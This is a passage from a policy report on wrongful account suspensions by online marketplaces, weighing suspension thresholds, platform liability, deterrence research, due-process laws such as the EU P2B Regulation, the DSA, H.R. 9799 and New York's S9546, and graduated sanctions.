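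Recent lawsuits in the United States have been about bad actors that platforms missed. *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout* (Pape, June 2026) reported that a federal judge had let fraud claims against Meta proceed over ads that impersonated a Bank of America executive. The judge found that Meta's AI tools may have helped to build the ads. Other claims may fail. Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reported that a California federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissing a similar suit "very compelling". MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) quotes Meta's argument that its terms do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. If plaintiffs start to win these cases and honest advertisers have no matching claim, Meta will have a reason to lower its threshold from 95%. Some lowering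 might be an improvement, but this kind of liability would set no point at which Meta should stop.

Liability for wrong suspensions would also give a platform reason to spend more on getting decisions right. In the example in the first section, about 35% of the flagged accounts were honest. Suppose a staff member could identify the honest ones without fail, at $300 per flagged account. If the platform loses only the $500 in fees from each wrong suspension, checking a flagged account saves it about $177 on average, which is less than the check costs, so it won't check. If it also had to pay for the seller's loss, the same check would save it more than $14,000 on average.

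Some errors would remain, and fees would rise to cover them. If a platform wrongly suspended 0.5% of honest sellers a year and paid each suspended seller $40,000, the cost would be $200 a year per honest account. In effect, every seller would be buying insurance against wrongful suspension. Many small sellers would probably accept that price, but one who makes $1,000 a year from a hobby might not.

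Full liability might not be enough if few sellers claim. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, give the usual formula, which sets a fine equal to the harm divided by the chance of having to pay it. By this formula, the treble damages in H.R. 9799 would be about right if one wrongly suspended seller in three won compensation, and too high if most did.

The main danger is that platforms would avoid paying by turning people away. Louis Kaplow, in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, mentions doctors who may avoid high-risk patients for fear of mistaken malpractice claims. Marketplaces might avoid new sellers for a similar reason. New sellers have no record, so the platform is more likely to mistake them for fraudsters, and more of them are fraudsters.

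Suppose a platform expects $300 a year in fees from a new shop and has a 2% chance of wrongly suspending it. If the law set damages at a flat $40,000, the expected bill would be $800, and the platform would do better to refuse the application. If damages instead matched the seller's actual loss, which might be only $5,000 for a new shop, the expected bill would be $100, and the platform would still want the business. So damages tied to actual losses are much less likely than a fixed sum to keep out newcomers, at least those who start small. A new seller with a warehouse full of stock could still have trouble getting accepted.

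Another option is to make platforms pay only when they are careless, for instance by ignoring a valid invoice. A careful platform could then admit new sellers without worrying about every honest mistake. But a court would have to decide what counts as careful for a system it may not understand, and sellers harmed by careful mistakes would get nothing. Making platforms liable for the bad actors they miss also gives them a reason to refuse newcomers, and a person refused at the start usually has no lost sales to show a court.

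### What wrong suspensions do to deterrence

Catching more bad actors means wrongly suspending more honest people, and those wrongful suspensions can also encourage cheating. The economist Ivan Png showed in 1986 that both errors weaken deterrence. As Polinsky and Shavell explain, letting offenders go lowers the expected penalty for breaking the rules, while punishing innocent people reduces the benefit of obeying them.

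As in the first section, *c* is the share of bad actors caught and *f* is the share of honest accounts wrongly suspended. If losing the account costs a seller *L*, cheating pays when the gain exceeds (*c* − *f*) × *L*. With *c* at 90%, *f* at 0.5% and *L* at $40,000, a seller would have to gain more than $35,800 for cheating to pay. If *f* rose to 10%, that figure would fall to $32,000.

At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the loss of deterrence is tiny. It could be much larger for sellers whom the system keeps misjudging. If a seller whose listings are flagged for ordinary words expects a 60% chance of losing her account even when she behaves well, cheating adds only 30 percentage points to that risk. Cheating would then pay if she gained more than $12,000 from it. These figures don't apply to professional fraudsters, because they can replace an account, so it isn't worth $40,000 to them.

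In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (2012), Rizzolli and Stanca tested the theory on 192 students in Milan. In the basic version, each student had €10 and could steal €10 from another student. The fine for stealing was also €10. In the first study, with 48 students, 29.2% stole when the experimenters fined every thief and nobody else. When half of the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3% stole. When the experimenters fined every thief and also half of the students who hadn't stolen, 86.5% stole.

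In the second study, each of the other 144 students made a single decision. When half of the thieves escaped, 75.0% stole, compared with 91.7% when half of the innocent paid the fine. Rizzolli and Stanca attribute the difference to how much the students valued extra money, rather than to anger at injustice. A student who might lose all €10 despite being honest has more use for another €10 than a student who is sure to keep the first €10. When they changed the starting sums to make the students equally well off in the relevant outcomes, the difference disappeared. *In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) gives several reasons why wrongful convictions may do more harm to deterrence than wrongful acquittals, including people's special dislike of losses. The experiment supports the general conclusion, but Rizzolli and Stanca found no significant role for that dislike.

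The direction of these effects carries over to platforms, but their size is a poor guide to how large they would be there. With no errors, a student who stole in the game gained €10 and paid €10. Because the thief broke even, any error at all would make one choice more profitable than the other. The error rate was also 50%, a hundred times the rate in the marketplace example.

Wrongful suspensions don't always weaken deterrence. The economist Henrik Lando argued that mistakes about who committed an offence don't weaken it, because an innocent person runs that risk whether or not he also commits offences of his own. Suspensions based on links between accounts are similar, since a seller who might lose her shop over her husband's account faces much the same risk whether she sells genuine goods or fakes. Isaac Ehrlich pointed out that onlookers may believe a wrongly punished person is guilty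 and become more afraid of getting caught. That is possible on a marketplace too, but sellers hear about many of the mistakes from each other on forums.

Deterrence alone would be a bad guide to the threshold. Deterrence depends on *c* − *f*, so a platform that cared only about deterrence would keep lowering the threshold as long as *c* rose faster than *f*. If 1% of a million accounts belong to bad actors, raising both *c* and *f* by one percentage point would catch another 100 bad actors and suspend another 9,900 honest sellers.

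Kaplow's model avoids this by adding people who are deciding whether to do something useful, such as opening a shop. The fear of a mistaken punishment can put them off, and society loses whatever they would have produced. The more of them there are, the stronger the evidence a platform should require. Kaplow also notes that lowering the standard of proof and increasing enforcement effort are alternative ways to deter violations. A marketplace could deter counterfeiters by suspending accounts on weaker evidence, or by inspecting more shops and keeping its standard of evidence high. Inspections cost the marketplace money, while most of the harm from weak evidence falls on honest sellers.

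Fear of suspension can also make honest sellers too careful. Polinsky and Shavell mention that people take excessive precautions when a court might wrongly find them at fault. On a marketplace, a seller of greeting cards might remove every card for a brother. The platform would see fewer flags and might conclude that its filter was working.

### Guessed costs and priced livelihoods

A common-sense objection to all this is that nobody knows the costs. The $40,000 in the example is a guess, and a company that wanted a particular threshold could choose its guesses to suit. (A later section looks at measured losses.)

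But a rough guess can still be useful. If the seller's loss is $20,000, the threshold in the example falls from 0.80 to 0.67, and if it is $80,000, the threshold rises to 0.89. Even if the seller's loss is half the original figure and a missed bad actor costs three times as much, the threshold is about 0.41. This range is too wide to decide between suspending at 0.6 and at 0.7, but it rules out 0.10 for accounts like this one.

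A platform can also estimate a seller's loss instead of guessing, because it knows what each shop sold last month, how much stock is in the warehouse and how much money the platform is holding. Zadrozny and Elkan, in a paper whose abstract appears in Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, estimate both costs and probabilities because both are unknown for new cases. The estimates need some care because when a shop closes, some of its customers buy from a rival, so part of the seller's loss is another seller's gain. If half of the $40,000 goes to rivals, the loss to sellers as a whole is $20,000, and the threshold is again 0.67.

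Kaplow raises a more serious version of the objection, criticising earlier work for treating the costs of the two errors as constants. Both costs depend on how people behave, which in turn depends on the threshold. If a platform becomes known for suspending honest shops, some people will never open one, and their losses won't appear in any record of suspensions. Kaplow concludes that a fixed standard such as 50%, 75% or 95% certainty would be best only by chance. The simple formula has a related weakness because it is applied to one account at a time. A platform could partly correct for this by changing the threshold in small steps and watching whether fewer honest people apply, but it would struggle to tell which missing applicants were honest.

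Every suspension threshold already implies a price for a livelihood, although other critics object to setting one at all. If a missed bad actor costs $10,000, a platform that suspends accounts at a 0.10 probability of abuse is acting as if wrongly closing an honest shop costs about $1,100 in total. Writing that figure down at least lets the seller dispute it.

Elkan says that costs "are not necessarily monetary", and gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as examples. Counting only dollars would favour large businesses, which lose more money when a platform closes their accounts. According to the Reuters articles reproduced by the Pulitzer Prizes, Meta blocked a small advertiser after as few as eight flags for promoting financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. A platform could instead measure the harm in months of household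 income. A $40,000 loss might then count for more if it was a family's whole income than if it was a large retailer's loss from one bad week.

This argument won't satisfy someone who thinks a platform owes each seller a fair decision regardless of the total cost of errors. At a threshold of 0.80, up to one in five sellers who score just above it are honest, and the platform knows this when it suspends them. A seller in that group can accept every figure in the calculation and still object that nobody looked at her evidence.

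## The case for proof and a hearing before suspension

An honest seller who scores just above a threshold of 0.80 has a complaint that better cost estimates can't answer. The third position, which starts from this complaint, is that a platform owes each seller reasons, evidence about her own conduct and a chance to reply before it cuts off her income, and that even a carefully chosen threshold can't replace these.

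### Why a good threshold may not be enough

In 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so no spectator can prove that he paid. If the organisers sue a spectator at random, the probability that he sneaked in is 0.501. A civil court normally requires only that a claim be more likely true than not, yet most people feel that he should not have to pay. The organisers have no evidence about him beyond the share of the crowd that sneaked in. By the same reasoning, they could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

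Risk scores often rest on facts about the group a shop belongs to, such as new shops or shops that share an office network with a fraudster. Raising the score required for suspension reduces the number of mistakes, but the evidence is still about the group. A forged invoice, by contrast, is evidence about the seller who sent it. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because all evidence depends to some extent on how people usually behave. Still, it explains why a seller who loses her shop over her husband's account can feel that nobody has accused her of anything.

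Asking the seller for proof also makes decisions more accurate, which should appeal to people who set thresholds by cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 accounts score 0.80, so 80 are bad and 20 are honest. The platform asks each for a supplier's invoice, and 90% of the honest sellers and 10% of the bad ones send one that looks genuine. Then 18 of the 26 accounts that send one are honest, compared with only two of the 74 that don't. A platform that suspends first can ask for the invoice afterwards, but then the 18 honest sellers lose their income while they wait for somebody to review it.

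The US Supreme Court has faced a similar question about when the Constitution requires a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it required officials to hold a hearing before stopping a person's welfare payments, because someone entitled to the money might have nothing to live on during an appeal. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), it allowed New York to suspend a harness-racing trainer's licence without a prior hearing after his horse failed a drug test, but required the state to offer him a prompt hearing afterwards.

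These rulings bind governments, not companies, but by analogy they would support a hearing before a suspension that would take away a household's only income. They would support a prompt hearing afterward when the platform already has strong evidence about the particular seller, though a shared internet connection is much weaker evidence than a failed drug test.

The analogy is weaker if sellers can easily take their business elsewhere. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told Capitol Releases that sellers "are locked in, and Amazon knows it". *The Online Sellers Bill of Rights*, a summary from the office of Rep. Balint, the congresswoman behind H.R. 9799, puts Amazon's share of online transactions at roughly 40%. The Disruptive Competition Project replies in *A Bill of Rights for Whom?* that Amazon had only 10.34% of all US retail sales in 2025. It also cites a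 survey of 1,500 small businesses that sell goods online, in which 70% used more than one sales method and those on marketplaces used four on average.

Both sides' figures could be right. But a seller who lists on four marketplaces still depends on one if it brings in nine-tenths of her orders, and 30% of the businesses surveyed had only one sales method. Businesses with more than one would still need time to replace what they lost, since sellers can't take their reviews and search rankings to another marketplace.

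### What European law already requires

European law gives sellers some of what supporters of this position want. Article 4 of the P2B Regulation requires platforms to give sellers 30 days' notice of termination. When a platform restricts or suspends a seller's individual goods or services, it must send the seller its reasons by the time the restriction or suspension takes effect. The reasons must include the contents of any third-party complaint, and the platform must let the seller clarify the facts through its complaints process. If the platform then reverses its decision, it must reinstate the seller without undue delay.

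A platform can skip the 30 days' notice if the law requires it to terminate the account sooner, or if it has an imperative reason recognised by national law. It must still send its reasons promptly, unless the law forbids it to disclose them. For proven repeat infringers, it can skip both the notice and the reasons.

The 30 days' notice also applies only to termination. A marketplace that suspends every listing "pending review" has to give its reasons but can suspend them immediately. A seller could therefore lose three months of sales to a suspension that began without warning, while a seller facing termination would have a month to sell stock and find another marketplace.

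The DSA helps creators as well as sellers. Article 17 applies when a platform suspends an account or stops payments because it considers the user's content illegal or contrary to its terms. By the time the restriction starts, the platform must tell the user which facts and rule it relied on, how to challenge the decision, and, where relevant, whether software made the decision or found the content. The explanation must be as precise as reasonably possible.

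Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint shows that it was wrong, and it can't leave decisions on complaints to software alone. So the DSA guarantees human involvement at the complaint stage, but software can still make the first decision and suspend the account immediately. Small platforms are generally exempt from Article 20. (Article 21 adds outside dispute settlement, and Article 23 requires a warning before a platform suspends people who frequently post illegal content. Later sections cover both.)

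Neither law sets a standard of proof, so a platform can comply even when its evidence is weak, by describing that evidence clearly. The description still helps the seller, who can then respond to the evidence.

The four governments that opposed repealing the P2B Regulation (Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands) argued that without the 30 days' notice, sellers could not prepare for a termination or challenge it before it took effect. They also pointed out that each country enforces the P2B Regulation itself, whereas the DSA relies mainly on the country where the platform is established. A Dutch seller might therefore have to wait for a foreign regulator to act.

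The repeal has not passed. The Commission sent its proposal to the Council, which represents the member states' governments, in November 2025. By June 2026, the Council's Presidency saw substantial agreement on the P2B provisions, according to the Council of the EU's *Guidance for further work* (2026). A later Council text added a review every three years of whichever articles survive. The Council agreed its position in October, but the European Parliament has not finished negotiating its own. Those negotiations have paused after a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus* (December 2026) by the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv.

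Amazon's contract with sellers makes a similar distinction between termination and suspension. Until 2019, Amazon could close or block an account immediately without giving a reason. German and Austrian competition authorities opened inquiries into its terms, and in July 2019 Amazon agreed to change them worldwide. From that August, sellers got 30 days' notice if Amazon ended the contract for its own convenience.

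But Amazon kept the right to suspend an account immediately if it thought the seller had seriously broken the rules or somebody might be using the account for fraud. It promised to give reasons for these suspensions unless doing so might hinder an investigation or help the seller get around its safeguards. Nearly all the suspensions sellers complain about are of this immediate kind. Brian Ott, the toy seller in Pennsylvania, lost access to his account four months after the new terms took effect, and the 30 days did not help him.

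### The Online Sellers' Bill of Rights

Becca Balint, a Democrat from Vermont, introduced the *Online Sellers’ Bill of Rights Act of 2026* (H.R. 9799) in the US House of Representatives on 21 July 2026. The bill would direct the FTC to write rules that include a "presumption of innocence" for sellers. A platform could not suspend a seller, withhold stock or freeze funds "solely on the basis of suspicion", and would have the burden of proving a violation.

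The platform could hold a seller's goods for up to 30 days, but would then have to release them unless it had proved them counterfeit or otherwise unlawful. It could keep a seller's money for longer than 30 days only if it showed by a "preponderance of evidence", meaning that it was more likely than not, that the money came from unlawful transactions.

The word "unlawful" makes the bill's rule on funds stricter for platforms than its sponsor suggests. The *Online Sellers’ Bill of Rights Section-by-Section Analysis*, from Rep. Balint's office, says that proof a seller broke a platform's own rule is enough for the platform to keep the money, but under the bill's text it isn't enough. A shop that resells genuine toys without the written permission a marketplace demands may break the marketplace's rules, but the sales are generally legal, so the marketplace would have to pay out under the text.

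If the platform held a seller's stock or money, it would have to notify the seller in writing within 72 hours, giving its reasons and the appeal procedure. When it investigated or suspended a seller, it would have to identify the rule at issue, provide "the relevant facts, reports, or documentation", state the proposed penalty, and explain how to appeal and how long the appeal should take. Generic or template replies would not meet these requirements.

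The bill is surprisingly weak on hearings, given its aims. The 72 hours start when the hold does, so the seller learns of the hold afterwards. The bill sets no deadline for explaining a suspension. The phrase "proposed penalty" suggests that the explanation should come before the suspension, but the FTC would have to settle that in its rules. The bill also sets no time limit for deciding appeals and doesn't require anyone outside the platform to hear them, although Balint's office says the bill is meant to give sellers an "impartial" way to resolve disputes.

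The bill also might not protect creators who earn a living from videos, because it defines a third-party seller as someone who sells goods.

The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Balint introduced it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026), an entry in a legislation tracker, lists nine sponsors, all Democrats, and no amendments or further action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

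### Thirty days to investigate a suspicion

The ban on acting on suspicion is hard to reconcile with the 30-day limit on holds. A platform that needs proof before it can hold any stock would not need 30 days to look for it, but if the platform can hold stock that long without proof, the ban may not prohibit much. Liz Morton, a journalist who covers online marketplaces and is sympathetic to the bill, reads the 30 days as time for the platform to investigate in *Online Sellers’ Bill Of Rights Targets Marketplace Holds, Suspensions And Policy Changes* (2026). She thinks Congress should clarify how the two rules interact.

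Rep. Balint's office offers a way to reconcile them. In its reading, the ban covers "unsubstantiated suspicions or speculation", and the platform has to prove its case before penalising a seller for more than 30 days. Some evidence, short of proof, would therefore be enough for a penalty of up to 30 days. This is a sensible scheme, and courts usually try to avoid reading one part of a law in a way that makes another part pointless.

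But the text gives the 30 days only for stock and funds, not for suspensions. A platform with some evidence but no proof might therefore be able to suspend a seller indefinitely, or might not be able to suspend her at all.

In the earlier example of the shop that takes orders for consoles it doesn't have, the platform has several warning signs but no complaints on the second day. The strict reading would keep the shop open until customers start to complain. On the sponsor's reading, the platform probably has enough evidence to suspend it for 30 days, and by the end of that time the failure to deliver should have shown that the shop had no consoles.

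The greeting card case is harder to judge because a platform could argue that 60 matches with the word "Brother" are some evidence of trademark infringement, and the bill doesn't specify how much evidence makes a suspicion more than speculation. If the FTC accepted any software match as evidence, the ban would rarely protect the people it was written for.

### More likely than not

The preponderance standard requires a probability just above 0.5. Under the cost formula, that threshold is right only if a wrong suspension and a missed bad actor do equal harm. In the earlier marketplace example, a wrong suspension cost $40,500 in total and a missed bad actor cost $10,000, so the threshold was about 0.80.

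If 100 accounts each have a 0.60 probability of being bad, they all meet the preponderance standard. Suspending them all costs $1,620,000, because 40 of them are honest, while leaving them alone costs $600,000. A platform that counted everybody's losses would leave these accounts open, even though the preponderance standard would allow it to suspend them. Meta's internal threshold for banning advertisers was 95%, far higher than the one in Balint's bill.

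Preponderance is too strict in other cases. If an account's goods could do $1 million of damage, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.04. The platform should at least remove the goods long before it has proof.

A platform might even meet the standard without examining anyone's evidence. In the example at the start of the report, the system flags 13,950 accounts, of which about 65% are bad. Any flagged account is therefore more likely than not to be bad, and the platform could suspend all of them, including 4,950 honest ones. If the base rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, only about 15% of the flagged accounts would be bad, and the same flag would no longer meet the standard. This is the same problem as in the rodeo example. To avoid it, the FTC would have to require evidence about the particular seller as well as a sufficient probability. The duty to hand over facts and documents helps, but the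 bill doesn't rule out a risk score as one of those facts.

American law has higher standards of proof that the FTC could use. For example, courts require "clear and convincing evidence" before they end a parent's rights over a child, and lawyers often put that at a probability of around 0.75. The bill would let the FTC choose such a standard for stock, but it requires a preponderance of the evidence for funds and sets no standard for suspensions. The FTC could reasonably require more evidence for a termination than for a week's suspension.

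The burden of proof is separate from the standard of proof, and placing it on the platform may help sellers more than raising the standard. The burden determines who loses when there is little evidence either way. Morton describes a longtime eBay seller who, by the seller's account, had to show proof of purchase for a piece of art acquired more than 20 years earlier. The seller had no receipt, and eBay suspended the account. Few honest owners would still have a receipt after 20 years, so its absence is very weak evidence of wrongdoing. If eBay had the burden of proof, it would need evidence beyond the missing receipt to suspend the account.

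### Objections and replies

The critics are right that the bill's scope is badly drafted. The bill defines a third-party seller by reference to a "dominant platform" but never defines dominance. It regulates "critical trading partners", meaning any firm able to block or hinder a business from reaching customers or from using a service it depends on. Project DISCO points out that this definition sets no minimum size and could include app stores, payment processors and logistics firms. NetChoice adds advertising services and software vendors. A craft marketplace with three employees could owe the same duties, and face the same lawsuits, as Amazon.

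Morton, who supports the bill's aims, agrees that this is one of its biggest problems. Congress could fix it with a threshold based on revenue or the number of sellers, as it did when it limited the INFORM Consumers Act to high-volume sellers. A threshold wouldn't settle whether the law should reach beyond marketplaces. NetChoice observes that app stores and payment processors hold nobody's inventory, which is a good reason to exempt them from rules on inventory. But an advertiser or a card merchant can lose a livelihood to a mistaken suspension and needs an explanation as much as a toy seller does. Explaining a suspension can be harder for payment firms, because banking rules sometimes restrict what they can tell a customer.

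Both trade groups also object to releasing suspect goods after 30 days, and NetChoice stresses that the bill has no exception for an open police investigation. But platforms would need to show only that the goods were more likely fake than not, unless the FTC chose another standard. A test purchase or a statement from the brand would often be enough. For a product under an official recall, the platform would usually have proof on the first day, because US law already forbids selling it. The bill also requires the FTC to consider public health and safety when it writes the rules.

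The objection is stronger for goods that are difficult to test, such as a battery that might overheat. If the laboratory takes 45 days, the platform must release the batteries on day 30, and the seller can offer them elsewhere. The FTC could reduce the danger by letting a platform apply for more time if it shows that a test is under way, but the text would need an amendment to make that clearly lawful.

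Practical Ecommerce (2026), a trade publication for online merchants, says H.R. 9799 would not stop marketplaces from removing counterfeits or suspending fraudulent sellers. That is true once a marketplace has proof. The trade groups are worried about the days before it has proof, and their concern is justified if the suspicion ban is read strictly.

The third objection is to the bill's provision letting injured sellers sue in federal court even if they had signed an arbitration agreement. A seller who won would recover three times the loss plus legal fees. Project DISCO expects this to encourage weak and opportunistic claims, whose costs sellers and consumers would pay. Vague terms such as "suspicion" make such claims more likely, because neither side could predict who would win.

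A seller who has lost $5,000 can't sensibly pay a lawyer $20,000 to recover it. If sellers had no way to cover legal fees, platforms could ignore the rules whenever they harmed a small business. Only sellers who win have their fees covered, so a lawyer with a hopeless case would still risk working for nothing. Covering legal fees therefore seems easier to defend than automatically tripling every award, including those against platforms that made an honest mistake.

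NetChoice also warns that platforms would tell sellers less, because every automated notice could become evidence in a lawsuit. Telling sellers less would be risky under this bill, because an uninformative notice is itself a violation. A platform could instead have a person write each notice. At the $300 per check assumed earlier, reviewing all 13,950 flagged accounts would cost about $4.2 million, or a little over $4 for each of the million accounts on the site. A large marketplace could afford that, though real investigations might cost much more than $300, and a site with few honest sellers would spread the cost over fewer people.

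### New York's two-week warning

A New York bill includes the advance hearing for sellers that H.R. 9799 lacks. As Senator Sutton introduced it in March 2026, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), or S9546, would have required marketplaces to give sellers two weeks' warning before any suspension. The marketplace would also have had to send the seller documentation of each alleged offence, hear her defence, and let her fix the problem, for example by writing a missing refund policy.

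The original bill made no exception for fraud, so the imaginary ring with 50 accounts, each taking $500 a day, would have collected another $350,000 during the two-week warning period. The New York State Senate's amended version, S9546-A, lets a marketplace "limit" an account during that period if it reasonably believes that the seller is engaged in imminent illegal activity, fraud or similar deception that is about to affect consumers. The amendment also narrowed the bill from sales anywhere in the United States to sales in New York.

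| | H.R. 9799 | S9546-A |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before suspension | No fixed period | Two weeks |
| Urgent cases | No express exception | Marketplace may limit the account during the warning |
| Standard of proof | Preponderance for funds; FTC may vary it for stock; none stated for suspension | None stated |
| Stock and funds | Release after 30 days unless proved unlawful | No holding of anything unrelated to the alleged offence |
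| Appeals | Platform must give an expected timeline | Platform must respond within a week |
| Damages | Three times the loss | The loss or $50, whichever is greater; up to three times the loss for knowing or wilful violations |

S9546-A has its own gap. A marketplace that had sent its documents and listened to the seller could still suspend her on weak evidence after the two weeks. It would also have no deadline for releasing goods or money connected with the alleged offence. But it would have to release everything else at once, so a shop accused of selling one fake toy could recover the rest of its stock without waiting 30 days.

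The seller would also get a named contact in the department that decides on suspensions. That could have helped the UK seller who believed a rival was sabotaging him, because the Amazon representative who answered him could see almost nothing about the buyers involved.

Neither chamber has voted on the proposal. The amended Senate bill went back to the Committee on Internet and Technology. The identical Assembly bill returned to committee on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *A 10762* (2026). Both bills will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes them first.

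The amended text doesn't define limiting an account. If it lets a marketplace block all new orders, a limit would in effect be a suspension, and the two-week warning would offer little protection whenever the marketplace suspected fraud. An honest seller could keep earning while she answered the accusation if the marketplace could do no more than delay payouts, cap orders or hide the suspect listings.

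## The case for graduated sanctions

A marketplace can cap a seller's orders while it investigates an accusation against her, instead of immediately suspending or clearing her. Supporters of the fourth position want platforms to use steps like this much more often. They argue that the trade-off between wrong suspensions and missed bad actors is so painful largely because platforms consider only those two options.

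### A third option

In the earlier marketplace example, a wrong suspension cost $40,500 and a missed fraudster cost $10,000, so the platform suspended accounts when the probability of fraud was above about 0.80. Suppose it can also place a limited hold on an account, which lets the shop keep trading but delays its payouts for ten days while somebody checks it. The hold costs an honest seller $2,000, mostly because she can't reorder stock. A fraudster still does $1,500 of harm before the platform catches him.

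If *p* is the probability that the account is bad, the expected cost is 10,000*p* for leaving it alone, 2,000(1 − *p*) + 1,500*p* for holding, and 40,500(1 − *p*) for suspending:

| Probability that the account is bad | Leave alone | Hold | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $1,000 | $1,950 | $36,450 |
| 0.40 | $4,000 | $1,800 | $24,300 |
| 0.60 | $6,000 | $1,700 | $16,200 |
| 0.90 | $9,000 | $1,550 | $4,050 |
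| 0.98 | $9,800 | $1,510 | $810 |

Holding is the cheapest choice between about 0.19 and 0.96, which covers nearly all the accounts that people argue about.

Let *H* be what a hold costs an honest seller and *R* the harm that a bad one still does. Holding is then cheapest between

*H* / (*H* + C_FN − *R*) and (C_FP − *H*) / (C_FP − *H* + *R*)

That range exists only if *H*/C_FP + *R*/C_FN is less than 1. The first fraction is the milder penalty's damage to honest sellers as a share of the damage a suspension would do them, and the second is the share of the fraud that the milder penalty fails to stop. In the example, they add up to about 0.20. A penalty that did half the damage of a suspension and stopped only 40% of the fraud would give a sum of 1.1, so no platform should use it at any level of suspicion.

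The idea is old in computing. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, showed in papers from 1957 and 1970 when such a machine should decline to classify a character and pass it to a person. Engineers call this the reject option. A character can wait for review without harming anyone, but while a shop's case waits, an honest shop under a hold loses money and a dishonest one may take more orders.

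The value of a hold depends on what the platform learns during it. The $1,700 cost in the table is based on the platform knowing for certain who is honest by the tenth day. If nobody reviews the account, the platform ends the hold with the same 0.60 probability and the same two options. The better option still costs $6,000, which brings the total to $7,700, more than it would have cost to leave the shop alone from the start.

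Real evidence falls somewhere in between. Suppose the platform asks for a supplier's invoice during the hold and, as in the earlier example, 90% of honest sellers and 10% of bad ones send one that looks genuine. Of 100 accounts at 0.60, the platform releases 42, including six fraudsters who each do the full $10,000 of harm. It suspends 58, including four honest sellers. The average cost is $3,920 per account, about a third less than leaving them all alone.

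Meta has tested something close to graduated sanctions. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for stopping scraping, the automated copying of users' data, on Instagram and Facebook. Instagram's old rule disabled an account if its detection score was high enough and otherwise did nothing. The new system chose among nine options, including a warning screen, a text-message code and logging out one suspicious session. It predicted how each would affect scraping and ordinary use, then picked the one with the best trade-off. In a two-week randomised test on about 1.1 million flagged accounts, scraping was 59% lower under the new system than under the old rule.

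On Facebook, where the old rules already had a middle option, the reduction was only 4.5%. That fits the argument that the biggest gain comes from moving beyond two options, but Wilson and colleagues also spent much less effort tuning the Facebook version. The Instagram system also used 201 pieces of information about each account, so the extra options can't explain all of its reduction. Adding a single option, the warning screen, to a system that was already running provided a cleaner test. Scraping fell by a further 15%, with no measurable change in the time people spent on Instagram.

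The experiments provide less evidence about how penalties affect honest users. The classifiers that chose the accounts were about 90% precise, so only about one in ten accounts in the test belonged to honest users, and the average results mostly reflect scrapers. A penalty could have hurt the honest users badly without changing the average much.

### From a warning to termination

Legal scholars have made the same complaint about two options. In *Content Moderation Remedies* (2021), the law professor Eric Goldman criticised the habit of treating moderation as a choice between removing something and leaving it up. He sorted the alternatives into actions against the content, actions against the account, reduced visibility, financial penalties and a miscellaneous group. For a marketplace, the main ones look roughly like this:

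| Sanction | Effect on the seller | A case it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None yet, except that she learns which rule she broke | A missing refund policy |
| Listing removal | Loses sales of one product | A recalled charger, bought in good faith |
| Lower visibility | Fewer buyers see the product | A doubtful product claim that staff have yet to check |
| Sales cap | Can take only so many orders a day | A new shop with a rush of expensive orders |
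| Reserve | The platform keeps back part of each payout for a set time | A shop likely to owe a lot of refunds |
| Temporary suspension | Can't trade for a set time | An account that a broker may have sold |
| Termination | Loses the account for good | Forged invoices |

This ranking of sanctions by severity is only approximate. A cap of five orders a day doesn't affect a potter who gets three, but it nearly closes a shop that gets 300. Removing one listing is mild unless that listing brings in most of the seller's income.

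A cap on daily sales is particularly useful against a fraud ring with 50 accounts, each taking $500 a day. If the platform limits new accounts to $100 a day, the ring takes $50,000 during a ten-day investigation instead of $250,000. The cap wouldn't affect an honest beginner who sells less than $100 a day.

Graduated penalties also give sellers a reason not to commit worse violations. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970), the economist George Stigler pointed out that if a small theft and a large one carry the same punishment, a thief may as well commit the large one. On a marketplace, a seller who expects termination for a late tax form has little to lose by taking a last week of orders and shipping nothing. If she expects a sales cap instead, she has a reason to keep filling orders, because she still has a business to protect.

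In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom reached a similar conclusion by studying communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation water successfully for generations. Graduated sanctions were one of the features these lasting systems had in common. A first offender often paid very little, and penalties were higher for serious or repeated offences. Ostrom thought that a heavy fine on somebody who broke a rule during an unusual crisis could make that person resentful and less willing to follow the rules later.

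The farmers Ostrom studied, however, knew each other, often watched each other's fields, and couldn't come back under another name. A long-established shop on a marketplace is in a similar position because it has reviews and customers to lose. But Ostrom's evidence offers little reason to think that a fraudster with 50 rented identities would respond to a small penalty.

### Strikes and temporary bans

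YouTube's system for videos that break its content rules is probably the best-known example of graduated sanctions. A first violation usually brings a warning, which expires after 90 days if the creator takes a short training course and doesn't break the same rule again. For the next violation, YouTube issues a strike and blocks the creator from posting for a week. A second strike within 90 days extends the block to two weeks, and a third may end the channel. YouTube can also terminate a channel immediately for a single case of severe abuse.

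The penalties get harsher for serious or repeated violations, but the published steps don't account for how certain the platform is that a violation occurred. A violation that the software barely detected counts as one strike, the same as an obvious one. Creators who disagree can appeal.

*How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (Bickert, 2023) explains that Facebook used to resort quickly to long penalties, such as a 30-day block on posting. In 2023, Meta changed the system so that restrictions typically begin at the seventh violation, except for serious offences, partly because it sometimes gets decisions wrong. Waiting for seven violations is a crude way for Meta to become more certain that a user has broken the rules before restricting the account.

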